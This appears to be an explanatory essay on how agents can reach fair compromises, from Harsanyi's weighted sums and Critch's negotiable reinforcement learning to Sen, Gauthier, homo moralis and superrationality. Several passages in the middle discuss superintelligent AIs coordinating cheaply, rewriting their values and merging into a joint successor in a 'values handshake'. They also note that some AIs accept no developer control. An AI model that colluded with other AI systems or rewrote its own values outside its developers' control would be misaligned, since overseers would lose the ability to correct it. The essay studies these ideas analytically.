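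Some critics resist the conclusion by denying that a group should obey independence. Suppose Ann and Bob both want the only banana and have equal weights. Giving it to Ann, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin are equally good under the weighted sum, but many people would think the toss is better because it is fair. Other critics accept the Pareto condition for known outcomes but reject it for gambles. Critics also dispute whether Harsanyi's utilities measure wellbeing. This matters a lot for his defence of utilitarianism but less for a compromise, since the parties are trying to reconcile what they want.

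The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so two groups could satisfy every assumption and still treat Bob very differently. But parties who have bargained their way to the Pareto frontier have in effect chosen weights. Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that any point on the frontier can be read afterwards as the result of maximising some weighted sum. In Tomasik's ecology example, the agreement that gives each side 61.8 corresponds to weights of about 0.55 for the welfarists and 0.45 for the ecologists. Equal weights would give the ecologists 75 and the welfarists 50, which is no more than the welfarists expect from fighting.

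### Merging instead of fighting

Unlike people who share a fund or a company, AI systems might be able to rewrite their own values to match a shared charter. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two ways that companies can cooperate. They can trade, but then they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to two AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both.

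He returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He thought AIs would probably coordinate more easily than humans can, and on a larger scale, for example by combining their utility functions.

The blogger Scott Alexander called such a merger a "values handshake". LessWrong's *Values handshakes* reproduces his example, in which humans have built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips. Aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two fought when they met, they would suffer the usual damage of war. The winner might also end up too weak to resist a third party, and the losing side might destroy everything.

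A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI could sign a treaty and take half the universe each. Alexander thinks superintelligences that trusted each other would have a better option. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a conflict, each could replace its own programming with that of a successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The successor could use every resource for whichever product it suits best, without trading, and would present a united front to outsiders.

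Alexander published the post on April Fools' Day, and in it he also imagined superintelligences in different universes joining a similar pact without any contact. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* lists doubts about that larger idea, including that two superintelligences might merge only with each other. The handshake between two AIs that have met doesn't depend on the larger idea, but it does depend on what a 60–40 mix means, which is less obvious than it seems.

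### What the summed vector leaves out

Tomasik represents a value system as a vector of the weights it gives to different things. If those things are happiness, knowledge, complexity and paperclips, a hedonistic utilitarian has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), and someone with broader tastes might have (0.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0). Each person judges a change by multiplying its size in each dimension by their weight for that dimension, then adding the results. A change of (+2, −1, +1, +4) is worth 2 to the hedonist and 1.97 to the other person.

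Following a suggestion by Adrian Hutter, Tomasik considers setting each vector's length by the number or power of its supporters and then adding the vectors. In his example, a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, so the sum is 2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1). He interprets this as giving two thirds of the resources to paperclips and one third to staples, as one would expect from a compromise based on power.

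But an agent that took (2, 1) as its utility function wouldn't divide the resources like that. It would score each paperclip at 2 and each staple at 1, and if both took the same resources to make, it would produce only paperclips. The staple maximiser would do better to fight, since that gives it a one in three chance of everything. So a compromise in proportion to power can't simply use power as the weights in a sum.

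When each product excludes the other, the frontier is a straight line. The two sides' shares add up to 1 under any arrangement, just as they would in a fight that used up no resources, so no arrangement can give both sides more than such a fight would.

If staples can hold paperclips, the frontier changes, but the summed vector is still (2, 1). The table shows what an agent with this summed utility function would make if one unit of resources produces either one paperclip or one filled staple. For comparison, fighting gives the two sides an expected 0.67 paperclips and 0.33 staples.

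| Paperclips held by each staple | Score of a filled staple | What the joint agent makes | Paperclips, staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Only paperclips | 1, 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | Only paperclips | 1, 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Any mixture | From 1, 0 to 0.5, 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | Only filled staples | 0.6, 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | Only filled staples | 0.7, 1 |

The bottom row is the only one in which the outcome is sure to be better for both sides than fighting. At 0.6, the paperclip maximiser would refuse, even though it has the greater weight.

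The sum also leaves out bargaining leverage. Suppose each staple can hold half a paperclip, and the parties divide the resources two to one, in proportion to their power. If the staple maximiser fills its staples, the paperclip maximiser gets 0.83 instead of 0.67, while the staple maximiser still gets 0.33. The staple maximiser therefore has no reason to fill them unless it gets a larger share, and it could ask for up to two thirds of the resources before the paperclip maximiser would prefer to fight. The vector (2, 1) represents each side's goal and strength, but not what they could build together or which of them could refuse.

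### Why a fixed weight may not be enough

In the table, the joint agent's output jumps from one extreme to the other when a filled staple's score passes 2. Changing the weights has the same effect. If a staple holds 0.6 of a paperclip, the joint agent makes only plain paperclips when the weight on paperclips is more than 2.5 times the weight on staples, and only filled staples when it is less. At exactly 2.5, every mixture scores the same. The agent therefore never has a unique preference for an outcome in the middle of the frontier, where a fair bargain often lies.

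The parties can reach that outcome by bargaining over the odds of different weights. They might agree to toss a coin between weights of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, and build a successor with the winning pair. The first pair leads to 1 paperclip and no staples, and the second to 0.6 paperclips and 1 staple. Before the toss, the expected result is 0.8 paperclips and 0.5 staples, which both sides prefer to fighting. If only one of the two products can be made, a lottery can match the balance of power exactly by giving all the weight to paperclips with a probability of two thirds and to staples otherwise.

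Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes the same difficulty in general terms. A single pair of weights may pick out a flat stretch of the frontier, and parts of that stretch may be worse for one side than its fallback. To remedy this, he allows a jointly owned machine to draw a random number at the start and then follow whichever policy the number selects. He also suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves.

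The case for a lottery is strongest when the parties want something they can't divide. With paperclips and staples, they could instead instruct the successor to spend half the resources on each, although it would then follow a rule about shares as well as a weighted sum. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists need neither a lottery nor a rule about shares, because their frontier is curved and each pair of weights leads to a single outcome.

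### When the parties disagree about the facts

So far the parties have agreed about how likely each outcome is. Critch finds that when they disagree, a joint agent with fixed weights is generally not on the Pareto frontier. To reach the frontier, the agent must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. As observations come in, it must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to them.

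Suppose two owners of a machine start with equal weights, and one puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9 while the other puts it at 0.1. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to 1. If it stays dry, the weights are reversed. A second day of rain after the same two forecasts would make them about 0.99 and 0.01. Harsanyi's formula covers the case where both owners give rain the same probability, so the weights stay equal.

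Both owners would agree to this in advance because each cares most about having control in the weather they expect. The owner who expects rain gives up control on dry days, which they think are unlikely, in return for control on rainy days. The other owner finds the exchange equally favourable.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake between them or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

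No fixed weights can produce that result. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives it all to Alice if her weight is above two thirds. Weights that shift when the robot sees the colour do produce the result. After the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.9, so giving her the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20.

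But the gain exists only while Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's colour. Whatever a neighbour believed about the colour, they would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob a combined utility of 30, since one of them gets the whole cake, whereas splitting it gives them 40. If Alice and Bob came to agree that the two colours were equally likely, each would expect 15 from the bet and would rather have half the cake. This gives some support to the critics who reject the Pareto condition for gambles, because it shows that two people can favour the same plan for reasons that can't both be right.

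Critch's result therefore requires that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should learn from his opinion instead of betting against it, and Critch suggests that she might offer him some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. Tomasik expects highly rational agents to have little trouble with disagreements of fact, because each should treat the other's belief as evidence. If he is right, the weights would rarely change much.

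The arithmetic is the same as for updating beliefs on new evidence. Critch points out that the joint agent therefore behaves as if one side were right about both facts and values, and it were uncertain which side that was. If one side forecasts the weather correctly, the agent treats this as evidence for that side's moral aims too. Critch regards this link as a fiction produced by the mathematics. He adds that a person whose mind worked roughly like this might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

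### Would the losing side honour the bet?

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and put it in a simulated grid. The agent acts for two parties, called principals. One wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2.

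In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first heads for goal 2, then turns towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. By then the second principal's weight relative to the first's has fallen to about 17% of its starting value (0.8^8 ≈ 0.17). In a world where moves can fail, the first one does. The first principal had given that failure zero probability, so its weight drops to zero and the agent never works for it again. A party to this sort of agreement therefore takes a very large risk by being completely certain of something.

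Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the second principal, which loses, would expect at each step by its own beliefs. It stays optimistic until the agent turns, and then its estimate falls sharply. Desai and colleagues note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. It agreed to the plan because of the reward it expected, and now it knows it has lost. Its values haven't changed, and it still thinks a fight would be worth as much as before, unless the agent has since gained enough power to prevent one.

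Critch and Russell likewise say that such bets could help negotiations succeed, provided that the principals are still willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Setting a minimum weight might keep the loser from leaving. In the cake example, a minimum of 0.4 would do this, because the robot would always split the cake. But each side would then expect 20 instead of 27, which would remove the whole gain from betting. Whoever loses a lottery over weights may also want to leave.

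A full merger deals with this because none of the original parties remain to back out. In Alexander's handshake, the successor has replaced both original AIs by the time it acts. Nations that share an AI system would still exist afterwards, with their own armies, and could change their minds. Critch and Russell say that future work will have to model owners who keep some control.

### What a merger requires

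Before two agents can combine their values, each needs to know the other's. A party may gain by overstating its fallback or exaggerating how much the machine's decisions affect it, and Critch lists this among the problems a workable system must solve. Reading the values directly would be safer than relying on what each side reports, but nobody can yet reliably identify a trained neural network's goals, which may be so entangled with the rest of the network that they can't be extracted separately. Two such networks might still be able to build a successor that averages their evaluations of each outcome, but to set the weights in that average, they would have to know what those evaluations mean and how strong they are.

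Both sides must also be able to check that the successor will pursue the agreed objective. They could design the successor together, build it somewhere both can monitor, and transfer their resources gradually before shutting themselves down. Checking an AI's source code is harder than monitoring its construction site, and a hidden flaw could mean that one side has handed its resources to a successor that serves only the other.

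Some AIs may be unable to merge. If one AI's design lets its developers shut it down or change it, and another AI accepts no such control, a single successor can't satisfy both designs.

The successor also has to keep its objective. Tomasik's compromise payload would stop factions from grabbing more than their share of space, because every probe would carry the same agreed values. But he doubts that complex systems that keep learning for billions of years can reliably preserve their goals. Copies in galaxies that can't communicate might diverge in beliefs and values, and could eventually come into conflict.

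## Moral preferences as a way of committing to cooperate

Building a joint successor takes two agents, but an agent can change its own preferences alone. If Rebecca and Christopher each no longer wanted to campaign when the other didn't, both could give to Oxfam without a contract, a shared fund or anyone to enforce the deal. The economist Amartya Sen described this way out of the prisoner's dilemma in *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974). He argued that people can better satisfy their actual preferences by acting as if they had different ones.

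### Acting on preferences one doesn't have

Sen compared three ways a player might rank the game's four outcomes. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists them as follows.

| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Defecting alone | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Second | Both cooperate | Defecting alone | Cooperating alone |
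| Third | Both defect | Both defect | Defecting alone |
| Worst | Cooperating alone | Cooperating alone | Both defect |

A player with assurance preferences wants to do whatever the other player does, while a player with other-regarding preferences wants to cooperate whatever the other does. If Rebecca and Christopher both act on other-regarding preferences, both give to Oxfam, and each gets 0.6 instead of 0, measured by their original values. With assurance preferences, they reach the same result if each is confident that the other will give. Sen concluded that people should encourage one another to have such preferences, or at least to act as if they did.

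In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) later distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps a stranger out of sympathy feels better when the stranger does, while someone who helps out of commitment does so because it seems right, even if they would be better off not helping. A single ranking can't show both what is good for such a person and what they think they ought to do, so Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, Harsanyi had already given each person an ethical ordering and a subjective one, but his account offered no way to choose between them when they conflicted. Rebecca could rank the other-regarding ordering above the assurance ordering, and both above her actual preferences, and still find it hard to act on the other-regarding one.

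Sen was criticising the assumption that people always pursue their self-interest. Rebecca's temptation to defect comes from her convictions about guns, so for her a "moral preference" is a preference about how to treat people with different convictions.

Macintosh objects to the idea of acting *as if* one had different preferences. If Rebecca still prefers defecting alone to mutual cooperation as an outcome, but reverses that ranking when she decides what to do, her preferences contradict each other. Macintosh calls such an agent "conflicted, not moral". Sen could accept the conflict because, according to Peacock in *Conclusion*, Sen rejects the assumption that every choice must be based on one of the agent's own goals. Macintosh and Sen disagree about what a preference is, but Christopher has a more practical worry, that someone who still wants to defect might do so when it matters.

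### How much weight is enough

Sen's orderings give only ranks, so they don't show how much Rebecca's preferences would have to change. To measure this, suppose she maximises her own utility plus *a* times Christopher's. Giving to Oxfam lowers her own utility by *c* and raises his by *b*, so it changes her total by *ab* − *c*, whatever he does. She therefore gives once *a* is at least *c*/*b*, which is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. This is equivalent to the earlier preference-mixing threshold of 0.35, where the two weights had to add up to 1.

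Sen's other-regarding ordering requires much more than cooperation in this game does. To prefer cooperating alone to defecting alone, Rebecca would need an *a* above 1, which means caring more about Christopher's values than her own.

Her preferences could also change in a way that gives no weight to Christopher's utility. The economists Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, a working paper whose final version Alger and Weibull (2013) published in *Econometrica*, describe an agent with the utility function

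(1 − *k*) × own payoff + *k* × own payoff if both acted alike

They call this agent *homo moralis* and *k* its degree of morality. At *k* = 0 it is the selfish agent of economics textbooks, and at *k* = 1 it does whatever would be best if everyone did the same, an idea they take from Kant's categorical imperative. Researchers have since trained language models on such preferences.

If Rebecca has these preferences, giving to Oxfam loses her 0.7 in the first part of the formula. In the second part, she compares both of them giving to Oxfam, worth 0.6, with both of them campaigning, worth 0. The total change is −0.7(1 − *k*) + 0.6*k*, or 1.3*k* − 0.7. In general, the change is *kb* − *c*, so she gives once *k* reaches *c*/*b*, the same threshold of 0.54 as before.

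In some other prisoner's dilemmas, homo moralis may cooperate only part of the time. Alger and Weibull give an example with payoffs of 7 for defecting alone, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2 for cooperating alone. Two such agents never cooperate if *k* is 1/4 or less, and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. For values of *k* in between, each cooperates with a probability between 0 and 1, which is 2/3 when *k* is 1/2.

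The Kantian weight has an advantage when the parties have different values, because Rebecca can use it without deciding how Christopher's utilities compare with hers. The *a* she needs, like any weight on his utility, depends on the units chosen for his utilities. Her *k* stays at 0.54 whatever those units are, because both parts of the formula use only her own payoffs.

The two kinds of preference also lead to different behaviour when a project needs both parties. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) uses the stag hunt, in which a hunter who goes for a hare gets 1 whatever the other does. Two hunters who go for the stag get *R* each, where *R* is more than 1, but one who goes for it alone gets nothing. If Christopher is hunting hares, Rebecca can't help him by going for the stag, so no amount of concern for him will make her switch. As homo moralis, she would value the stag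 at *kR* and the hare at 1. If *R* is 2, she goes for the stag whenever *k* is above one half, so two such hunters always hunt the stag together.

But homo moralis needs to know what counts as both players acting alike, and people with opposed causes may not agree on that. If Rebecca takes it to mean that Christopher also gives to gun rights, the outcome is worth 2 to her, compared with 0.6 if both give to Oxfam, so she campaigns at every value of *k*. She gives to Oxfam only if she describes campaigning as funding one's own side, because both doing that is worth 0 to her. Alger and Weibull assume that the two players are in symmetrical positions, but they suggest that their model also covers unequal positions if people don't know beforehand which one they will occupy. Rebecca would then choose a rule as if she might turn out to be on either side of the gun debate.

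Homo moralis can also leave others worse off than a selfish person would. In an example that Alger and Weibull credit to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, everyone in a country always makes the same move and gets, say, 0.5 from each meeting. A selfish visitor would make the other available move, which gives the visitor 1 and the local person 2. A Kantian visitor (*k* = 1) chooses the policy that would be best if both players followed it, regardless of what the locals actually do. That means making the locals' move 60% of the time, which leaves the local person with an average of only 1.1.

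### Choosing one's values is another prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Rebecca considers adopting a weight of 0.54 or more on Christopher's utility. With that weight, she would give to Oxfam whatever he does. By her original values, this leaves her 0.7 worse off than campaigning, whether or not he adopts such a weight too. Choosing how much weight to give the other side therefore poses the original dilemma again, as does choosing *k*.

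Assurance preferences are safer, because someone who has them will defect if they expect the other player to defect. But no fixed weight can produce them in the donation game. Rebecca needs an *a* above *c*/*b* to prefer cooperating with a cooperator, but below *c*/*b* to prefer defecting against a defector, so her preferences have to depend on what Christopher does.

Guilt could have this effect. Suppose Rebecca would feel guilt of *g* if she campaigned while Christopher gave to Oxfam, but none if they both campaigned. If she thinks he will give with probability *p*, campaigning leaves her better off by *c* before guilt, and her expected guilt is *gp*. She therefore gives to Oxfam when *p* is at least *c*/*g*. If her guilt would be 1.4, she gives when she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that he will. If it would be below 0.7, she campaigns even if she is certain he will give.

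Pavel Panchekha's blog post *Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma* shows how rational players might choose to have such a preference. In his game, mutual cooperation is worth 5 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Before they play, each can acquire a distaste for betraying a cooperator, which lowers their payoff for doing so from 6 to 4. Each player uses their original utility function to choose their new one, and can see what the other has chosen.

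If both players keep their temptation payoff at 6, both defect and get 1. If only one lowers it, both still get 1, because the one who lowered it can see that the other will defect, and so defects too. If both lower it, there are three equilibria: both cooperate and get 5, both defect and get 1, or each cooperates half the time, for an average of 3 by their original values. Lowering one's own temptation can't hurt, whatever the other player chooses, and it may raise the result from 1 to 5. It is much easier to justify than unconditional concern, which would have left a player with 0 if the other hadn't changed.

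But the new preferences don't guarantee cooperation, since mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Sen thought it would be enough for players to know that they were all rational and had assurance preferences. Macintosh replies that this isn't enough when they choose in secret. Each wants to cooperate if the other will, but neither can infer from this that the other will. In Panchekha's game, a player should cooperate only if they think there is at least an even chance that the other will. If they disliked betrayal more, so that it was worth 2 to them instead of 4, a one in four chance would be enough.

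Even with stronger distaste, each player must know that the other has changed. In a second post, *Moral Prisoners*, Panchekha explains that if Christopher has a change of heart that Rebecca can't see, she may still expect him to defect. She will then defect too, and he gains nothing from his new conscience. She also has to worry that he is pretending. If he convinces her that he has changed when he hasn't, she will cooperate and get 0, while he gets 6, which is more than he would get if they both cooperated.

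A fishing example in Alger's review shows that a player can gain from a change of values that hurts the other, though Panchekha suspects this can't happen. Two people fish in the same lake, and each one's effort reduces what the other gets. If both care only about their own payoffs, each fishes with an effort of 4 and gets 16. Suppose one becomes spiteful and values their own payoff minus half of the other's. If the other can see this, they expect heavier fishing and cut their own effort to about 3.9, while the spiteful one raises theirs to about 4.5. The spiteful fisher's own payoff rises slightly, to 16.02, and the other's falls to 14.98. Keeping their original values didn't protect the second fisher, because once their neighbour was committed to fishing hard, their best response was to fish less.

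Alger reports that the opposite happens when each person's effort makes the other's more productive. Visible altruism then benefits the altruist because it leads the other person to work harder too. If the lake is changed into a team project with an interaction of the same size, the stable *a* is 1/3, and each member gets about 46.9, compared with 44.4 if both were selfish. The donation game lies between these cases, since the cost and benefit of Rebecca's gift are the same whatever Christopher does. She gains nothing by showing him that she has a fixed concern for his values, because that won't change his behaviour. To change it, she has to show him that her cooperation depends on his.

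### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality around this kind of conditional cooperation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with people who share that disposition, even when defecting would leave them better off at the time. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever leaves them best off. If people can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers cooperate, but no one cooperates with a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, and that it is then rational to act like one.

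People can't read each other perfectly, and Gauthier assumed only that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge them better than by guessing. How well they need to judge depends on how many constrained maximisers there are. Suppose they make up half the population, recognise each other with probability *p*, and mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own with probability *q*. In the donation game with Rebecca's numbers, a constrained maximiser expects 0.5 × 0.6*p* − 0.5 × 0.7*q* from a random encounter, and a straightforward maximiser expects 0.5 × 1.3*q*. The constrained maximiser does better if *p* is more than about 3.3 times *q*. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time, they do better as long as they are fooled in less than 27% of their meetings with straightforward maximisers. If they are only a tenth of the population, that limit falls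 to about 7%, so this kind of morality is hard to establish while few people have it, even if it would be easy to maintain once many did.

The best-known objection is that a disposition to cooperate conditionally stops being useful once the other person has cooperated. Macintosh imagines that Rebecca and Christopher show each other that they are conditional cooperators, and that Christopher then gives to Oxfam. Rebecca had a reason to acquire the disposition because it led him to cooperate, but now that he has, she can't lose his gift by defecting. By Gauthier's own standard, an action is rational if it follows from the disposition that it is in one's interest to have, and it is now in Rebecca's interest to be disposed to defect. If she is rational, she will change back and campaign. Christopher can foresee this, so he won't cooperate in the first place.

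She could avoid the problem if her disposition were impossible to drop. Macintosh accepts that it would be rational to acquire a mechanism that forced her to cooperate with people who had the same one. But he argues that her cooperation would then be forced, and the act would still be irrational by Gauthier's standard. This matters for Gauthier's aim, which was to prove that morality is rational. It matters much less to Christopher, who gets his 1.3 as long as she gives to Oxfam.

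Macintosh's own solution is for Rebecca to change her preferences, not only her disposition. Her current preferences are best served if she comes to want to cooperate with suitable partners, since they will then cooperate with her. Once she has the new preferences, she most wants to cooperate, so she isn't tempted to change back when her turn comes. She maximises both when she changes her preferences and when she acts on the new ones.

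He has to specify the new preferences carefully, because if each player wanted to cooperate only if the other wanted to, neither would have a definite preference for the other to respond to. He avoids this circle by making the condition depend on part of the other player's ranking. Rebecca's first priority is to defect against anyone who is likely to defect or who would cooperate or defect unconditionally. Her second is mutual cooperation. She also wants to cooperate with anyone who has the same two priorities in the same order and isn't likely to defect. She can check whether Christopher's top two priorities fit this description without knowing what he will do, and he can check hers.

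These preferences protect Rebecca from exploitation and do well against everyone, but they have an ugly consequence, which Macintosh's account shares with Gauthier's. Rebecca would take advantage of people who cooperate unconditionally, because she doesn't need to cooperate to win their cooperation. If Christopher had simply decided to give her values a generous weight, she would let him give to Oxfam while she went on funding gun rights, and he would get −0.7.

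Macintosh also leaves some puzzles open. People may not be able to choose what they want just because wanting it would be useful. And if Rebecca has really given up her old preferences, it isn't obvious how an outcome that would have satisfied them benefits her now. The second puzzle is less troubling for moral aims than for selfish ones, because Rebecca wanted less gun control and less poverty in the world, and she can bring about some of that even if her motives change.

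### Emotions that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank, whom Alger names among the founders of the study of how preferences evolve, proposed an explanation of how people could acquire preferences they can't choose or drop at will. In his account, emotions such as guilt and sympathy can act as commitments. People who would feel bad about cheating have a reason to keep a bargain even when nobody would find out. They can't switch the feeling off when it becomes inconvenient, and it tends to show in their faces and voices in ways that are hard to imitate. Others can therefore recognise them as good partners, and what they gain from working with other good partners can outweigh what they lose by not cheating.

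This fills two gaps. Guilt changes the payoffs just when Gauthier's agent would want to drop the disposition, and a blush is better evidence of the disposition than an announcement. This also makes the choice of values less deliberate, since a person may be born with a conscience or acquire one through upbringing, without ever calculating that it would benefit them.

Some people will still learn to fake the signs, and checking for fakes takes effort. Suppose that in the donation game, people with a conscience cooperate with any partner they accept. They can find out for certain whether someone else has a conscience, but checking lowers their payoff by 0.13. If they check and pair up with each other, each gets 0.6 − 0.13 = 0.47. If they don't check, and a share *h* of the population has a conscience, each expects 1.3*h* − 0.7. The two payoffs are equal when *h* is 0.9. Below that level it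 is worth checking, so the cheats are left with each other and get 0, and conscience should spread. Above it, people stop checking, and the cheats get more than anyone else. The population therefore tends towards 90% with a conscience and 10% without. Frank likewise expected honest and dishonest people to continue to coexist.

### What survives when preferences are hidden

Visible signs can't explain moral preferences between strangers who have no chance to observe them. Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would survive if nobody could see anyone else's. In their model, people from a large population meet in pairs and act on their own preferences, knowing only how common each preference is. Preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common, through inheritance or learning. A preference is stable if people who have it do better than any small group of newcomers who behave differently.

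The answer depends on how often people meet others of their own type. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity, which is the chance that someone of a given type meets another of that type, minus the chance that someone of a different type does. The index is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type. Their main result is that homo moralis is stable when its degree of morality *k* equals this index. Selfishness is stable if the index is 0 or if nobody's payoff depends on what others do. Otherwise, newcomers can generally do better than a selfish population if that population behaves differently from this homo moralis.

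The donation game shows why both too much and too little morality are unstable. Suppose the index is 0.5 and everyone has a *k* of 0.6. They all cooperate and get 0.6. A rare defector gets 0 in the half of its meetings that are with other defectors and 1.3 in the rest, an average of 0.65, so defectors spread. Now suppose the index is 0.6 and everyone has a *k* of 0.5, which is too low for them to cooperate. They all get 0. A rare cooperator gets 0.6 in the 60% of its meetings that are with other cooperators and −0.7 in the rest, an average of 0.08, so cooperators spread. Cooperation survives only if the index is at least *c*/*b*, or 0.54 in this game. The biologist William Hamilton reached the same condition for helping relatives, with genetic relatedness in place of the index.

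Alger and Weibull work out the index for several kinds of meeting:

| Who meets | Index of assortativity |
|---|---|
| Full siblings who take after a parent | 0.5 |
| Half-siblings who take after a parent | 0.25 |
| Full siblings who each take after a parent with probability 0.8, and otherwise after a random adult | 0.32 |
| Business partners, if 30% team up with a former schoolmate and the rest at random | 0.3 |
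| Hunting partners, if 40% of young men have moved to another community | 0.6 |

Even full siblings fall just short of the 0.54 that Rebecca and Christopher's game requires, and only the hunters exceed it. The required index would fall below 0.5 if Rebecca and Christopher each valued a gift to Oxfam more than a third as much as a gift to their own campaign. So the model predicts that hidden morality will solve only those prisoner's dilemmas where the benefit is large compared with the cost.

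Alger adds that hidden altruism is less secure than homo moralis, even with the same weight. In the stag hunt, a population of altruists can settle into a pattern where each hunts the stag only some of the time, and newcomers who always hunt it then do better. In the donation game, altruists and homo moralis behave identically, so neither can displace the other.

Alger and Weibull also expect the same person to be quite moral within the family, where the index is high, and quite selfish in a large anonymous market. If gun rights and gun control campaigners each learn from their own side how to deal with people, they will meet their own type mostly within their own movement. The index could then be close to 0 for dealings between the two sides, and the model would predict selfishness where compromise would be most useful. The index would be higher if people willing to compromise sought each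 other out across the divide, as Ord's onlooker made possible for Rebecca and Christopher.

The model explains how moral preferences could become common, but it doesn't give someone who lacks them a reason to adopt them. Its payoffs measure whatever makes a type spread, which could be children or imitators, and a cause can attract imitators without achieving its aims. The model covers only symmetrical interactions between two people. Alger and Weibull leave larger groups and truly unequal positions for later work.

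Critics of Kantian reasoning object that it treats one person's choice as if it could control another's. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2021) cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who sees it as a form of magical thinking. Istrate replies that people do reason this way when they judge whether an act is moral, so it is worth studying whether or not they should. Homo moralis has a further defence, because *k* is a weight in its preferences, not a belief about what the other player will do. If her *k* were 0.6, Rebecca could still give to Oxfam while certain that Christopher would campaign, knowing that she would end up with −0.7 by her original values.

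## Compromise between agents who reason alike

Unlike homo moralis, a superrational agent doesn't need moral preferences, because it relies on a belief about how others reason. Rebecca still wants gun rights to win, but if she thinks Christopher reasons much as she does, her own decision is evidence about his.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) explains the idea with a simplified version of a game Douglas Hofstadter played with his friends. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply with C or D, without talking to one another. A C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and a D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each person cares only about their own money. Whatever the others send, a person gets $5 more by sending D than by sending C. But each person gets $38 if everyone sends C, and only $5 if everyone sends D.

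Hofstadter also wrote in the letter that he had picked all twenty for their skill at reasoning about strange situations like this one. If there is one rational answer, each of them can expect the others to find it too, and they all do better if that answer is C. Hofstadter compared them to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. No child influences another's answer, but a child who gets 39 can be confident that the others will too if they divide correctly. The comparison assumes that the problem in the letter has a right answer, as a division problem does, but decision theorists disagree about what it is.

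### How alike two people have to be

Causal decision theorists judge an action by its effects. They would tell Rebecca to campaign, because her gift can't affect Christopher's. Evidential decision theorists judge an action by how well she can expect things to go if she takes it, counting her choice as evidence about his.

Suppose Christopher's choice matches Rebecca's with probability *p*, whichever choice she makes. If she gives to Oxfam, he does too with probability *p*, so she expects *pb* − *c*. If she campaigns, he gives to Oxfam only with probability 1 − *p*, so she expects (1 − *p*)*b*. Giving to Oxfam is at least as good when *pb* − *c* ≥ (1 − *p*)*b*, which simplifies to

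(2*p* − 1)*b* ≥ *c*

With *b* at 1.3 and *c* at 0.7, *p* has to be at least 0.77. If *p* is 0.9, she expects 0.47 from giving to Oxfam and 0.13 from campaigning. If *p* is 0.6, she expects 0.08 from giving to Oxfam and 0.52 from campaigning.

The term 2*p* − 1 is the difference her choice makes to the probability that he cooperates, which is *p* if she does and 1 − *p* if she doesn't. That difference has to be at least *c*/*b*, or 0.54, the same number Rebecca needed as her degree of morality. A high rate of agreement isn't enough by itself. If 95% of campaigners would campaign no matter what, any two of them will make the same choice about 90% of the time, but Rebecca's gift to Oxfam would be no evidence that Christopher will give too. She needs at least a 54% chance that he is reasoning as she is and will make the same choice, which is a lot to believe about a political opponent.

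What she already knows about him can also weaken the evidence. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the replies tells one of the twenty players that 18 of the other 19 will send D. That player's sending C is then no longer much evidence about what the others will do, so D becomes the better reply. If the postal worker tells everyone something similar, nearly everyone defects and the prediction comes true. Oesterheld thinks players should commit in advance to ignoring such news. But people who deal with each other usually know a lot about each other's habits, so he expects superrationality to matter little between people on Earth.

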